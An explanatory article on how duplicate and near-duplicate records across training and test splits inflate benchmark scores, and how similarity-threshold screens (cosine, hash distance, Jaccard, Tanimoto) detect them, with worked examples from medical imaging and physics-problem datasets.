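# Near-duplicate samples across training and test sets: detection by similarity thresholds and effects on benchmark scores

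## Training sets, test sets and records that repeat across them

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases, such as what a photograph shows or whether a tumour will respond to a drug. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and scoring method, and researchers compare models by their benchmark scores. The score is an estimate of how well the model would do on all unseen cases, which nobody can measure directly. The estimate is fair only if the test cases are new to the model, and in many public datasets some of them are not. These datasets contain plain copies, files that a second group has deposited again under new names, and repeat measurements of one specimen. When one member of such a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can get the test case right by memorizing the training example.

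### Held-out data and cross-validation

A model that only stored the answer to every training example would score perfectly on those examples and fail on any others. The *Cross-validation* chapter in the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, opens with this extreme case of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to be useful on other data. Developers usually guard against this by fitting the model on one part of the data, the training set, and computing the score on the rest, the test set. In the guide's example, a simple classifier trains on 90 of 150 records of iris flowers and reaches an accuracy of 0.96 on the other 60.

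Holding data back is expensive when there is little of it, and a single split can be lucky or unlucky. K-fold cross-validation gets more out of the same records:

1. Divide the records into k parts of about equal size, called folds.
2. Train the model on k − 1 of the folds.
3. Score it on the fold left over.
4. Repeat until every fold has served once as the test, then average the k scores.

Five-fold cross-validation on the iris data gives scores of 0.96, 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, which average 0.98. A careful developer keeps a separate test set for the final evaluation, but in fields with small datasets researchers often report the cross-validated average as the main result.

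Both procedures assume that the records are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same process and that no record affects another. Under independence, the training records give no information about a particular test record beyond what they reveal about the population. A test record with a copy in the training set violates this condition. The scikit-learn guide notes that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In *Dataset Collections*, a study of public 3D medical scans, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) warn that cross-validation inside merged datasets becomes unreliable unless researchers control for duplicates, because the folds may share them. If a program assigns records to folds at random, the two members of a duplicate pair land in different folds with a probability of about 1 − 1/k, which is 80% for five folds and 90% for ten. Each member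 is then tested on a model that was trained on the other.

### Copies, replicates and look-alikes

An exact duplicate is identical to another record, byte for byte or value for value, like a scan uploaded twice under different file names. A near-duplicate differs from another record only by processing, noise or trivial edits, so knowing one tells you almost everything about the other. The standard example is a photograph re-saved at lower quality. Almost every pixel value may have changed slightly, so a byte comparison finds no match, even though the picture is the same.

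What counts as a near-duplicate is a matter of convention. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched two widely used image benchmarks for repeats and counted two images as near-duplicates if they came from the same camera shot, regardless of any later colour shift or scaling. Their "exact" class includes pairs in which almost all pixels are approximately the same, so the files need not be byte-identical. They put images with different content that a viewer can tell apart only at second glance in a separate class, "very similar". Similarly, *MONET* (2026), a large collection of captioned images, excludes crops, flips and watermarked copies but keeps different frames from the same series.

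*Rigor and Reproducibility Training Module 4*, a set of discussion questions from the US National Institutes of Health, defines technical replicates as repeated measurements of the same sample and biological replicates as parallel measurements of biologically distinct samples. Measuring one tumour sample twice gives two technical replicates, whose records differ by the noise of the protocol and the equipment. The records are near-duplicates if that noise is small, but with a poor instrument they may look no more alike than records of samples from two different people.

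Samples from two patients with the same disease are biological replicates, and a good model should be able to predict one from the other. According to teaching notes from Penn State, researchers who want to know whether tumours differ from normal tissue sample different tumours, because measuring the same tumour again only averages out measurement error.

Two samples from one patient are distinct specimens, so they meet the definition of biological replicates, but they share a genome, a treatment history and very often a hospital. They are therefore not independent for a model that will serve new patients. The same difficulty appears in the NIH module, where a reviewer compares a set of results to taking a thousand cells from one animal and getting "just one point". Trainees are then asked whether that always holds.

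A semantic duplicate has the same content as another record in different words or form, such as a pathology report and its German translation. Whether it acts as a duplicate depends partly on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered or translated 1,000 web documents and measured whether each original and its variant would push a language model's parameters in the same direction during training. In weak models, several kinds of variant, including translations, aligned with their originals no better than unrelated English texts did, but in stronger models the variants aligned consistently better. The experiment did not include test scores, but it suggests that a translated test item could be new to a small model and partly familiar to a large one.

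### Splits that keep groups together

When records come in known clusters, such as those from the same patient, batch or study, the analyst can use a group-aware split, which puts each cluster entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Splitting by patient is the most common form in medicine, where it is called subject-wise, as opposed to record-wise, cross-validation. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the relation between training and validation data should mimic the relation between the training data and the patients the tool will meet in the clinic. If the tool will be used on new patients, the test patients must be new too. M. A. Little restates the mechanism behind the concern in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. A flexible model can learn to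 recognise individual patients and, because the training data included their diagnoses, predict the diagnosis by identifying the patient rather than the disease.

How much repeated records raise a benchmark score depends on the metric. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* compares a split by image, which can put the same patient's images in both the training and test sets, with a split by patient. Under the split by patient, mean AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.976 to 0.934. Macro-F1, the average across diseases of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. The paper attributes a substantial part of the decline to patient-specific memorisation, but notes that regrouping by patient also changed the mix of cases, so the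 whole drop in F1 cannot be attributed to memorisation.

A batch is a set of samples processed together in the laboratory, on one plate or one scanner. Each batch leaves technical traces in the data. If most of the sick patients were in one batch and most of the healthy ones in another, a model can learn to classify samples by these traces instead of by signs of disease. Batch-blocked splits assign each batch entirely to either the training set or the test set.

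Leave-one-study-out validation uses each study in turn as the test set and trains the model on all the others. *Diagnosing the Information Limits of In Vitro Drug Release* applies it to 113 published studies of drug-carrying polymer particles. For one property of the release curve, R² (the share of variation that the model explains) fell from 0.156 under grouped ten-fold cross-validation to −0.061 under leave-one-study-out, which is worse than always guessing the average. Only two pairs of formulations from different publications had identical features, so copying between studies probably explains little of the original score, although this check would not have caught near-copies.

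These designs are not interchangeable, because each handles a different kind of dependence. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a software package for finding such errors in biomedical models, offers them as separate modes, alongside a time-ordered mode and one that combines several constraints. The analyst also has to choose them explicitly, and the scikit-learn function that most beginners use to split data cannot take groups into account.

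A group-aware split protects only against the repetition that its label records. Six invented records are enough to see this:

| Record | Patient label | Batch | Study | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | B1 | S1 | Tumour specimen A |
| 2 | P1 | B2 | S1 | Specimen A, measured again |
| 3 | P1 | B1 | S1 | Specimen B, from the same patient |
| 4 | P2 | B2 | S1 | Specimen C, from another patient |
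| 5 | Q1 | B3 | S2 | Record 1, deposited again under a new patient number |
| 6 | Q2 | B3 | S2 | Specimen D, from another patient |

A split by patient correctly keeps records 1, 2 and 3 together, but it treats record 5 as coming from a different person, so record 1 can be in the training set while its copy is in the test set. A split by batch is worse, because the laboratory measured specimen A in two batches and records 1 and 2 can now be separated as well. Leave-one-study-out guarantees the error here, although it looks like the strictest of the three. When S2 is the test set, record 1 is always in the training set, and half of the test set is a copy. The split does keep S1 and S2 apart, but no column in the table shows that two rows are the same measurement, so only a comparison of the records themselves would find the copy.

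### Duplicates as a form of data leakage

Repeated records belong to a wider family of errors. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define data leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from the way researchers collect, sample or pre-process the data. Since the relationship is absent from the population the claim is about, leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. They distinguish eight types under three headings:

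- **L1, no clean separation of training and test data.** The types are having no test set (L1.1), pre-processing both sides together (L1.2), selecting input features with both sides in view (L1.3) and duplicates in the dataset (L1.4).
- **L2, illegitimate features.** An example is using a patient's blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure. This heading has no subdivisions.
- **L3, a test set from the wrong distribution.** The types are temporal leakage, with test records older than the training records (L3.1), non-independence between training and test samples (L3.2) and sampling bias (L3.3).

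Copies fall under L1.4. Two samples from one patient fall under L3.2, where Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had the same patients in its training and test sets. Shared units are not an error under L3.2 if the claim concerns those same units, as with a device that learns one wearer's habits and then serves that wearer. Technical replicates could go under either type. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation of a data-checking tool, treats near-duplication and non-independence as one phenomenon at two levels, the individual sample and the unit it comes from. The distinction still matters in practice because splitting by patient label can prevent L3.2 but does not catch a copy that has acquired a new label. Korkmaz adds that a nearly identical training sample makes a test sample artificially easy even if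 neither contains any hint of the outcome, and that this can persist under a split that looks well designed. His package therefore searches for duplicates in a separate audit after fitting.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, across 17 fields, that documented leakage in a total of 294 papers. DataEval's documentation gives 329, the figure from the 2022 preprint, and describes them as papers whose findings failed once leakage was corrected. That description is too strong, since most of the reviewers only read the papers and did not rerun the analyses. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, updated in May 2024, has 41 reviews from 30 fields, which together identified 648 affected papers. Four of the 41 entries include duplicates among the pitfalls, and eleven include non-independence.

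A count of only four is weak evidence that duplicates are rare. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because most reviewers examined neither code nor data. A methods section can reveal a missing test set but usually not a repeated record, so this way of counting is likely to miss duplicates more than most other types of leakage.

### Two meanings of "generalisation gap"

Repeated records distort a quantity that goes by the name generalisation gap, and writers use that name for two different falls in score.

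*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) strictly defines the generalization gap as the difference between a model's true risk, which is its average error over the whole population, and its average error on the training sample. Nobody can compute the true risk, so practitioners use the test error instead. According to the textbook, this substitution can hide noise in the test set, reuse of data and shifts between populations.

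In medicine, the gap is often between scores on internal and external test data. Internal test data come from the same source as the training data. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* defines external validation as testing on an independent institution or cohort. *Integrating Genomics, Radiomics, and Pathomics in Oncology*, a review of cancer models, calls the drop in performance from internal to external data a generalisation gap and attributes it to differences in patients, scanners, staining and processing.

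Near-duplicates across a split make the training-to-test gap look smaller than it is and the internal-to-external gap look larger. They raise the internal test score towards the training score, but they don't raise the score on an external set without copies. Part of the apparent failure to transfer is therefore only the absence of inflation, which is the reported score minus the score the model would get if no test sample had a near-duplicate in training. An external set can also contain copies, because two collections with different names may both include the same older dataset. If a model trains on one and is tested on the other, its external score will be inflated too.

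## What a cosine threshold selects: the mathematics of the screen

To find copies that the labels miss, most screens score how similar two records are and flag every pair above a threshold. The score is usually cosine similarity, which is simple enough that an analyst can work out in advance what a given threshold will flag. On uncentred gene-expression data, a threshold of 0.995 can flag almost every pair.

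### The screen step by step

1. Represent each record as a vector, a list of numbers with the same length for every record. For a gene-expression sample this can be the level of each gene. For an image it can be the pixel values of a shrunken copy, or an embedding, the list of numbers by which a trained model represents the image.
2. Scale each vector to unit length by dividing it by its own length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
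3. For each test sample, find the training samples with the highest cosine similarity to it.
4. Flag every pair at or above the threshold.
5. Keep the cross-split pairs, which have one member in the training set and one in the test set. Under k-fold cross-validation, these are the pairs whose members fall in different folds.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so for unit vectors it is just the dot product. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Scaled to unit length, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Cosine doesn't depend on length, so (6, 8), which also scales to (0.6, 0.8), has a cosine of exactly 1 with (3, 4). For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so software that finds the nearest points also finds the highest cosines. A cosine of 0.995 corresponds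 to a distance of 0.1.

All five steps appear in *R/audit.R*, which runs the duplicate audit in Korkmaz's bioLeak package. By default, the audit uses plain cosine and a threshold of 0.995. It compares all samples with one another before picking out the cross-split pairs, and this order matters for large datasets.

The choice of embedding largely determines which samples count as alike. In *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for people who appear in pooled brain-scan collections under more than one identifier. They trained a network to give similar embeddings to scans of the same person and different embeddings to scans of different people. A high cosine between two embeddings suggests that the scans come from the same person, even if they were taken years apart. Li and colleagues call such pairs near-duplicates,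 although the two scans are separate measurements and can differ by much more than noise.

A test image with forty copies in the training set produces forty flagged pairs but counts only once in the overlap rate, the share of test samples with at least one near-duplicate in training. Many pipelines also merge linked pairs into groups so that a later split can keep each group on one side, but merging can group records that are not very similar. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline that removes repeated illustrations from digitised books, links two images if their cosine is 0.86 or more. If A links to B and B to C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.86² − 1 = 0.48.

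### Exact search, approximate search and the neighbour cap

An exact search computes the cosine of every test sample with every training sample, so it cannot miss a pair above the threshold. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) searches its whole collection this way. With 10,000 test samples, 50,000 training samples and embeddings of 512 numbers, this takes about 256 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The amount of computation becomes a problem when hundreds of millions of records must each be compared with all the others.

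Approximate search is fast because it skips most of the comparisons. *Institutional Books* uses a common method, a layered graph that links each vector to a few of its close neighbours. The search starts at an entry point, follows links to vectors closer to the query, and keeps a list of the best candidates found so far, 30 in this case. Because it doesn't check the whole collection, it can miss a neighbour, and the output doesn't show when this happens.

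Another way to save work is to run a crude comparison on every pair and a careful one on the pairs that pass. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) screened 3,064 brain slices, which form about 4.69 million pairs. Comparing thumbnails of 32 × 32 pixels left 33,432 candidates, which they then compared at full resolution. Among these candidates, 0.7% of all pairs, no pair from two different patients reached a correlation of 0.95. They did not measure how many true duplicates the thumbnails would miss, particularly among cropped or rescaled images.

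*Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) points out that a false candidate from the crude stage only wastes time, since the careful comparison will discard it. But a true pair that never becomes a candidate cannot be recovered later. The crude stage should therefore have a loose cut-off, which an analyst can test by planting altered copies and counting how many become candidates.

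Most large screens also cap the number of neighbours they retrieve for each sample, at 30 in *Institutional Books* and 500 in the pipeline of Li and colleagues. Heavily repeated records can fill the cap. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the remaining errors on the ImageNet photograph benchmark, shows a validation image of two dogs playing whose ten nearest training images are all of the same two dogs, so the training set may contain more that a list of ten would miss.

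The effect of capping each sample's neighbour list depends on which data the program searches. If it searches only the training set, one neighbour above the threshold is enough to count a test sample as duplicated, so the cap doesn't change the overlap rate. It can still hide further copies from anyone who wants to delete them all. If the program searches the pooled data, as *R/audit.R* does, similar samples from the sample's own side of the split can fill the list and exclude the one similar sample from the other side. The pair is then detected only if it appears in the other sample's list.

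The cap can also apply unexpectedly. According to the documentation in *R/audit.R*, the package considers only each sample's 50 nearest neighbours in datasets of more than 3,000 samples. In the code, if an add-on search library is present, the limit starts above 500 samples, or as soon as samples times features exceeds 1.5 million. With 20,000 genes per sample, that happens at 76 samples. The function then returns at most 5,000 cross-split pairs, the most similar first. If a dataset had more than 5,000 exact cross-split copies, the list would therefore omit all its noisier duplicates, and an overlap rate calculated from it would be a lower bound.

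### Why unrelated samples can score 0.995

Cosine measures the angle between two vectors as seen from zero. If all the vectors lie far from zero in the same direction, the angles between them are small whatever the samples have in common. A simple model of gene expression makes this exact. Suppose that the logarithm of a gene's expression in one sample is the sum of three independent parts:

- a profile common to all samples, in which the genes have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation (SD) of 2, because some genes are active almost everywhere and others are nearly silent
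- biology specific to the sample, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5
- measurement noise, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.1

The numbers are only illustrative. Two unrelated samples share only the profile, while two technical replicates also share the biology and differ in the noise.

The cosine between two samples is the average product of their values across genes, divided by the average squared value within a sample. The average squared value is 7² + 2² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 53.26, since the cross terms cancel when there are many genes. For two unrelated samples, the average product is 7² + 2² = 53, because they share only the profile. Their cosine is 53/53.26, or 0.9951. Technical replicates also share the 0.25 that comes from biology, so their cosine is 53.25/53.26, or 0.9998.

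Subtracting a mean before scaling changes these numbers a lot. Subtracting each sample's own mean removes the 49 but keeps the 4, because genes still differ from one another in the same way in every sample. The cosine then becomes the Pearson correlation, which is an option in *R/audit.R*. Subtracting each gene's mean across samples removes the whole profile.

| Subtraction before the cosine | Unrelated samples | Technical replicates | Effect of a 0.995 threshold |
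|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53/53.26 = 0.995 | 53.25/53.26 = 0.9998 | Flags nearly every pair |
| Each sample's own mean (Pearson) | 4/4.26 = 0.94 | 4.25/4.26 = 0.998 | Flags replicates only |
| Each gene's mean | 0/0.26 = 0 | 0.25/0.26 = 0.96 | Flags neither |

The threshold and the data are the same in every row. If the gene means are not subtracted, 0.9951 is just above the cut-off, so running bioLeak's default settings on such data would return a list of mostly unrelated samples. After subtraction, the same cut-off misses typical replicates.

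Subtracting the mean does not make the replicates stand out more, at least in this model. In each row, the gap between the cosine and 1 is 26 times as large for unrelated samples as for replicates (0.26 against 0.01, over the same denominator). A threshold of 0.999 on the plain cosine would separate the two groups. Subtraction spreads the scores out, which makes a bad threshold easier to notice, but a cut-off cannot be interpreted without a record of which mean the analyst subtracted.

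Pearson correlation also reduces the effect of sequencing depth in expression data. If a laboratory sequences one sample twice as deeply as another, the logarithm of every gene's count rises by roughly the same constant. Pearson correlation cancels that constant by subtracting each sample's mean, a step plain cosine omits.

One difficulty with subtracting gene means is that some of the result is automatic. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after their common mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1). For 1,000 such vectors the average is −0.001, whatever the samples are, so an average near zero does not show that the vectors capture anything useful.

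Scores also become unreliable for samples near the mean. If one specimen's biological signal has an SD of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its replicates score 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, because subtracting the mean leaves about as much noise as signal. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes the same problem in text data, where centring and then rescaling inflates the leftover vectors of the more typical group. In one set of stories, this reversed a genuine effect.

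Batches are a more serious complication. Suppose that each batch shifts every gene by a random amount with an SD of 0.5, and that the data contain many batches, so the overall gene means do not absorb the shifts. After subtracting those means, two unrelated samples from the same batch score 0.25/0.51 = 0.49 because they share the batch's shifts. Two measurements of one specimen in different batches also score 0.49 because they share the specimen's biology, so no threshold can separate these duplicates from unrelated samples in the same batch. Subtracting each gene's mean within each batch would restore the values in the table, as long as every batch is large and has a similar mix of samples.

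### The same effect in learned embeddings

Embeddings from trained networks usually have a large common part too. As in the expression example, the typical cosine of two unrelated vectors equals the share of their average squared length that comes from the mean vector. For random counts with mean 3 and variance 3, that share is 9/12, so two unrelated lists of such counts have a cosine of about 0.75. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) simulated vectors from several distributions. Those with a non-zero mean gave high cosines, and standardising each coordinate removed the effect.

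Real embeddings can be much more crowded than that. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 random pairs of recordings in each of six datasets, using embeddings from emotion2vec, a model for recognising emotion in speech. The cosines ranged from 0.92 to 0.98. By the rule above, well over nine-tenths of the squared length of these vectors is common to all the recordings. Tsai and colleagues subtract the dataset's mean vector before computing any similarity, which is equivalent to subtracting gene means.

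In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, the embeddings of two arbitrary papers had a median cosine of 0.833. The median fell to −0.010 after the analysts subtracted the mean, removed the direction of greatest variation and standardised each dimension. Besides the mean, a few dimensions with oversized values can dominate the cosine, according to earlier findings reviewed in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026).

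The same cosine can therefore mean different things in different models. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched training text for programming problems that match test problems in content. Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were semantic duplicates, and the share rose almost steadily above that. In the uncorrected embeddings of *Beyond coauthorship*, 0.35 would be an unusually low score even for two unrelated papers.

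### Hash distance, Jaccard and Tanimoto similarity

A hash replaces a record with a short code. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 changes completely if any part of the input changes, so it finds only exact duplicates. Li and colleagues tested their hash on 100 brain scans. It matched all 300 variants with unchanged image content, such as copies with edited file headers, but none of the 100 copies in which they had altered a single voxel (a three-dimensional pixel).

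A perceptual hash, by contrast, encodes the coarse appearance of an image, often in 64 bits. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Watertight Data Splits*, a research poster on duplicate detection, defines the distance between two images as the number of bits in which their hashes differ. A small distance means a close match, so the screen flags pairs below the cut-off instead of above it. Re-compression and slight colour changes barely alter the hash, but it loses detail. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of brain tumour classifiers, screening by hash distance alone also flagged distinct brain slices, because they share anatomy and dark backgrounds. Pairs that differed in at most 6 bits therefore had to pass a second test, a normalised cross-correlation of at least 0.95 between their thumbnails.

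Normalised cross-correlation is the Pearson correlation of the pixel values. It removes differences in brightness and contrast but keeps whatever all brain slices have in common, just as Pearson correlation keeps the gene profile. This probably explains why slices from different patients can score high. Among Li and Oluwadare's candidates, the highest full-resolution correlation between slices from two different patients was 0.932.

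Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. For text, the items are usually short runs of consecutive words or characters. The score depends heavily on length. If the items are five-word runs, changing one word in the middle of a document alters five of them. A 100-word note has 96 runs, so 91 stay the same and its similarity to the original is 91/101 = 0.90. For a 20-word note, the similarity is 11/21 = 0.52. Short texts are also prone to false matches. *Zyda* (2024), which documents a large text dataset, examined 4.8 million pairs that its screen had marked as duplicates and found that the errors were concentrated among short documents.

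Tanimoto similarity is the usual measure for molecules. Chemists describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a yes-or-no list of which substructures it contains, and on such lists Tanimoto is the same as Jaccard. It is stricter than cosine. If two molecules have 100 features each and share 90, their cosine is 90/100 = 0.90 and their Tanimoto similarity is 90/110 = 0.82. Tanimoto also falls further when the molecules differ in size. If one molecule has 50 features and the other has those 50 plus 50 more, the cosine is 0.71 and the Tanimoto similarity is 0.50. A threshold from a study that used one measure will therefore give different results with another.

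### Few true pairs among millions

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce more false flags than correct ones, because the number of pairs is so large. A test set of 10,000 samples and a training set of 50,000 form 500 million pairs. Suppose that 330 of these are true near-duplicates and that the screen finds 90% of them, which is 297. If it also wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a million, it produces 500 false flags. Only 297 of the 797 flagged pairs are then real, so the screen's precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 37%.

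If each of these pairs involves a different test sample, the measured overlap rate would be 8%, while the true rate is 3.3%. Most of the flagged samples would not be duplicates, so comparing scores on the flagged and unflagged subsets would understate the effect of real duplicates. For 90% precision, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about one in 15 million.

A small validation sample cannot establish a rate like that. If an analyst checks 10,000 random unrelated pairs and finds no false flag, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 150,000 false flags in the full screen. *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* (2019) avoids this problem by checking only the hardest cases, the closest matches in a collection of 80,000 images to 4,400 query images that should have no duplicate there. A threshold that rejects all of these matches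 also rejects every other pair, so the check covers about 353 million pairs. This depends on the queries really having no duplicates.

The hardest cases are distinct records that resemble each other for a reason, such as two chest X-rays taken from the same angle. They matter because they produce the false flags in a real screen, which rarely come from pure chance. Lopez Fune shows that the cosines of independent, centred random vectors with m entries scatter around zero with a typical size of 1/√m. For 512 entries that is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.9 would be about 20 standard deviations from zero and would almost never occur by chance.

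*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) compared test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. It set the similarity threshold so that only 1% of the figures themselves would have a neighbour above it. The screen flagged 20 images in one benchmark, but inspection showed that at most one was a true duplicate. The other 19 matched images of different patients in the same view. The threshold was strict for medical figures in general but too loose for chest X-rays and CT slices, which look alike.

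Screens with better precision still need a person to check the pairs they flag. A reviewer accepted 5,123 of the 9,802 pairs that Li and colleagues' pipeline flagged in their own repository. For their image screen, Barz and Denzler decided against relying on a threshold alone because it would have produced too many false positives. They sorted the pairs by distance and inspected them by hand.

### Why a larger training set gets more flags

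Adding training records never removes a test sample's existing neighbours, so its highest similarity to the training set can only rise or stay the same. A fixed threshold therefore tends to flag more test samples as the training set grows, even if the new records contain no copies of them.

At the last example's false-flag rate of one in a million per pair, about 5% of test samples have at least one false match among 50,000 training samples, 39% among 500,000, and 99% among 5 million. These figures assume that false matches occur independently. In practice they cluster on samples of a common type, so fewer test samples would be affected, but the share would still grow with the training set. If adding unrelated data makes the training set ten times larger, the number of true pairs stays at 330 while false flags rise to 5,000, and precision drops from 37% to 6%.

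We can estimate from geometry how fast a test vector's highest cosine with the training set rises as that set grows. Suppose that N training vectors are spread evenly over directions in d dimensions. The number within a small angle θ of a test vector is roughly proportional to N × θ^d, so the nearest one sits at an angle of about N^(−1/d). Since 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, the gap between the highest cosine and 1 shrinks as N^(−2/d). Ten times as much data cuts the gap by about a fifth when d = 20, but by less than 1% when d = 500. Real embeddings usually vary along far fewer directions than they have entries, so the smaller value of d is often more realistic.

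Kazdan and colleagues measured this on 190 million already deduplicated web documents. They drew random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour. The average distance to that neighbour shrank about as the formula predicts in the smaller subsets but faster in the largest ones, which means the collection holds many more close neighbours than evenly spread vectors would. The share of documents with a neighbour above any fixed similarity threshold grew with subset size across the whole range.

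Part of this growth comes from true near-duplicates, because a larger sample is more likely to include both members of a pair. A random tenth of a collection, for example, has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a given document's near-duplicate. A higher flag rate in a larger dataset could mean more near-duplicates, more chances for a false match, or both, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

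One remedy is to compare each score with what unrelated data of the same size would produce. Xu and colleagues did this by using the same 1.85 million figures to set their threshold and to search for matches. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, do something similar for MRI slices. They centre the embeddings, remove the correlations between dimensions, and take each test slice's highest cosine to any training slice. They then compare random halves of the training set with each other to estimate a background, and express each test score as a number of standard deviations above it. Since a half contains fewer slices than the full training set, the background is slightly too low and the test scores are slightly too high. Duplicates within the training set raise the background, which can hide the copies the screen is meant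 to find.

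## How results change with the threshold: sweeps and tests on known pairs

Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.999 to 0.99 can take a test set from having few or no apparent matches in training to having a match for nearly every sample. Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, trained a network to grade dementia from 6,400 brain MRI slices and checked their split for leakage. They shrank each slice to 32 × 32 pixels, scaled the 1,024 pixel values to unit length, and recorded the highest cosine similarity between each of the 960 test slices and any of the 4,480 training slices.

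| Cosine threshold | Test slices with a training match | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 0.99 | 874 | 91.0% |
| 0.98 | 938 | 97.7% |
| 0.95 | 960 | 100.0% |

A cosine of 0.999 means that the pixel values of two slices differ by about 4.5% of the overall intensity, and 0.99 means about 14%. Re-saving a slice or adding faint noise would usually change a thumbnail by less than 4.5%, so the empty top row is fair evidence that the test set contains no re-saved copies. It gives little information about rotated or shifted copies, which would score lower.

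The 91% is harder to interpret because Deenadayalan and colleagues did not subtract a mean, so the dark background and bright oval common to all the slices raise every score. Two neighbouring slices of one brain could easily differ by 14%, and so perhaps could slices from the same level of two different brains. They attribute the high scores to neighbouring slices and altered copies on both sides of the split. This is plausible, but the dataset has no patient identifiers, so they could not measure how similar slices from different people are. Li and Oluwadare could do this for their brain scans because they had patient numbers. Deenadayalan and colleagues treat their test accuracy of 95.94% as an upper bound, which is sensible however the sweep is interpreted, since a random split of slices probably puts many patients on both sides.

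### Physics problems: what a looser cut-off adds

In the brain-scan sweep, nobody examined the flagged pairs. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, did have them examined, for text. The screen compares training problems for a language model with physics test questions in three stages:

1. Compute the Jaccard similarity of their five-word runs and flag pairs at 0.4 or above.
2. Compute the cosine of their embeddings from mxbai-embed-large, a public text model, and flag pairs at 0.85 or above.
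3. Have another language model read both problems and decide whether they are close duplicates or only share a topic.

Yang counts paraphrases and problems that differ only in their numbers as close duplicates, so many of these pairs are semantic duplicates rather than near-duplicates.

Yang compared 1,679 training problems with 500 test problems, using all nine combinations of three Jaccard cut-offs (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) and three cosine cut-offs (0.90, 0.85 and 0.80). A training problem counted as leaked if either score reached its cut-off. Changing the Jaccard cut-off made no difference, but lowering the cosine cut-off raised the share of training problems counted as leaked from 4.7% at 0.90 to 8.8% at 0.85 and 27.1% at 0.80. These percentages are not overlap rates, because they are shares of the training problems.

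The Jaccard results were flat because 56 training problems scored exactly 1 and all the others scored below 0.3. Yang removes formula markup, brackets and capital letters before the comparison, which makes copied problems identical. The flat sweep shows only this gap in the scores, not that the filter finds every duplicate. In another training pool, a reworded problem had a Jaccard similarity of 0.31 and a cosine similarity of 0.91, so the Jaccard stage missed it and the cosine stage caught it.

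The cosine stage catches such problems along with a great many others. Between SciInstruct, a public training set, and six physics benchmarks, it flagged 4,846 pairs. The judging model confirmed 134 of them as close duplicates. Yang reports the verdicts by band of cosine, and adding the bands from the top down gives the result for each possible cut-off:

| Cosine cut-off | Pairs flagged | Close duplicates among them | Share of flags that are correct | Share of the 134 found |
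|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 17 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 144 | 27 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.87 | 1,303 | 81 | 6% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 4,846 | 134 | 3% | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 removes every false flag but also 87% of the duplicates found at 0.85. The last column overstates how well 0.85 performs, because the judge saw no pairs below that threshold. It found 53 close duplicates between 0.85 and 0.87, so there are probably more below 0.85. The verdicts come from one model, Haiku 4.5, with manual spot checks, and Yang leaves validation against human labels to later work.

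These precision figures are specific to SciInstruct. With the same embedding and 0.85 cut-off, Yang flagged 66 pairs in the MMK12 training set, and the judge rejected all of them. In a third pool, 69 problems matched one benchmark at 0.85 or above, and manual inspection confirmed that all were variants of test questions. Pools that share sources with a benchmark contain many true duplicates, while other pools contain mostly problems on the same topics. The 27.1% in the sweep is therefore hard to interpret. Yang sorted the 92 problems that the cosine stage added at 0.85 into strong and weak paraphrases by cosine alone, so some may only share a topic with a test question.

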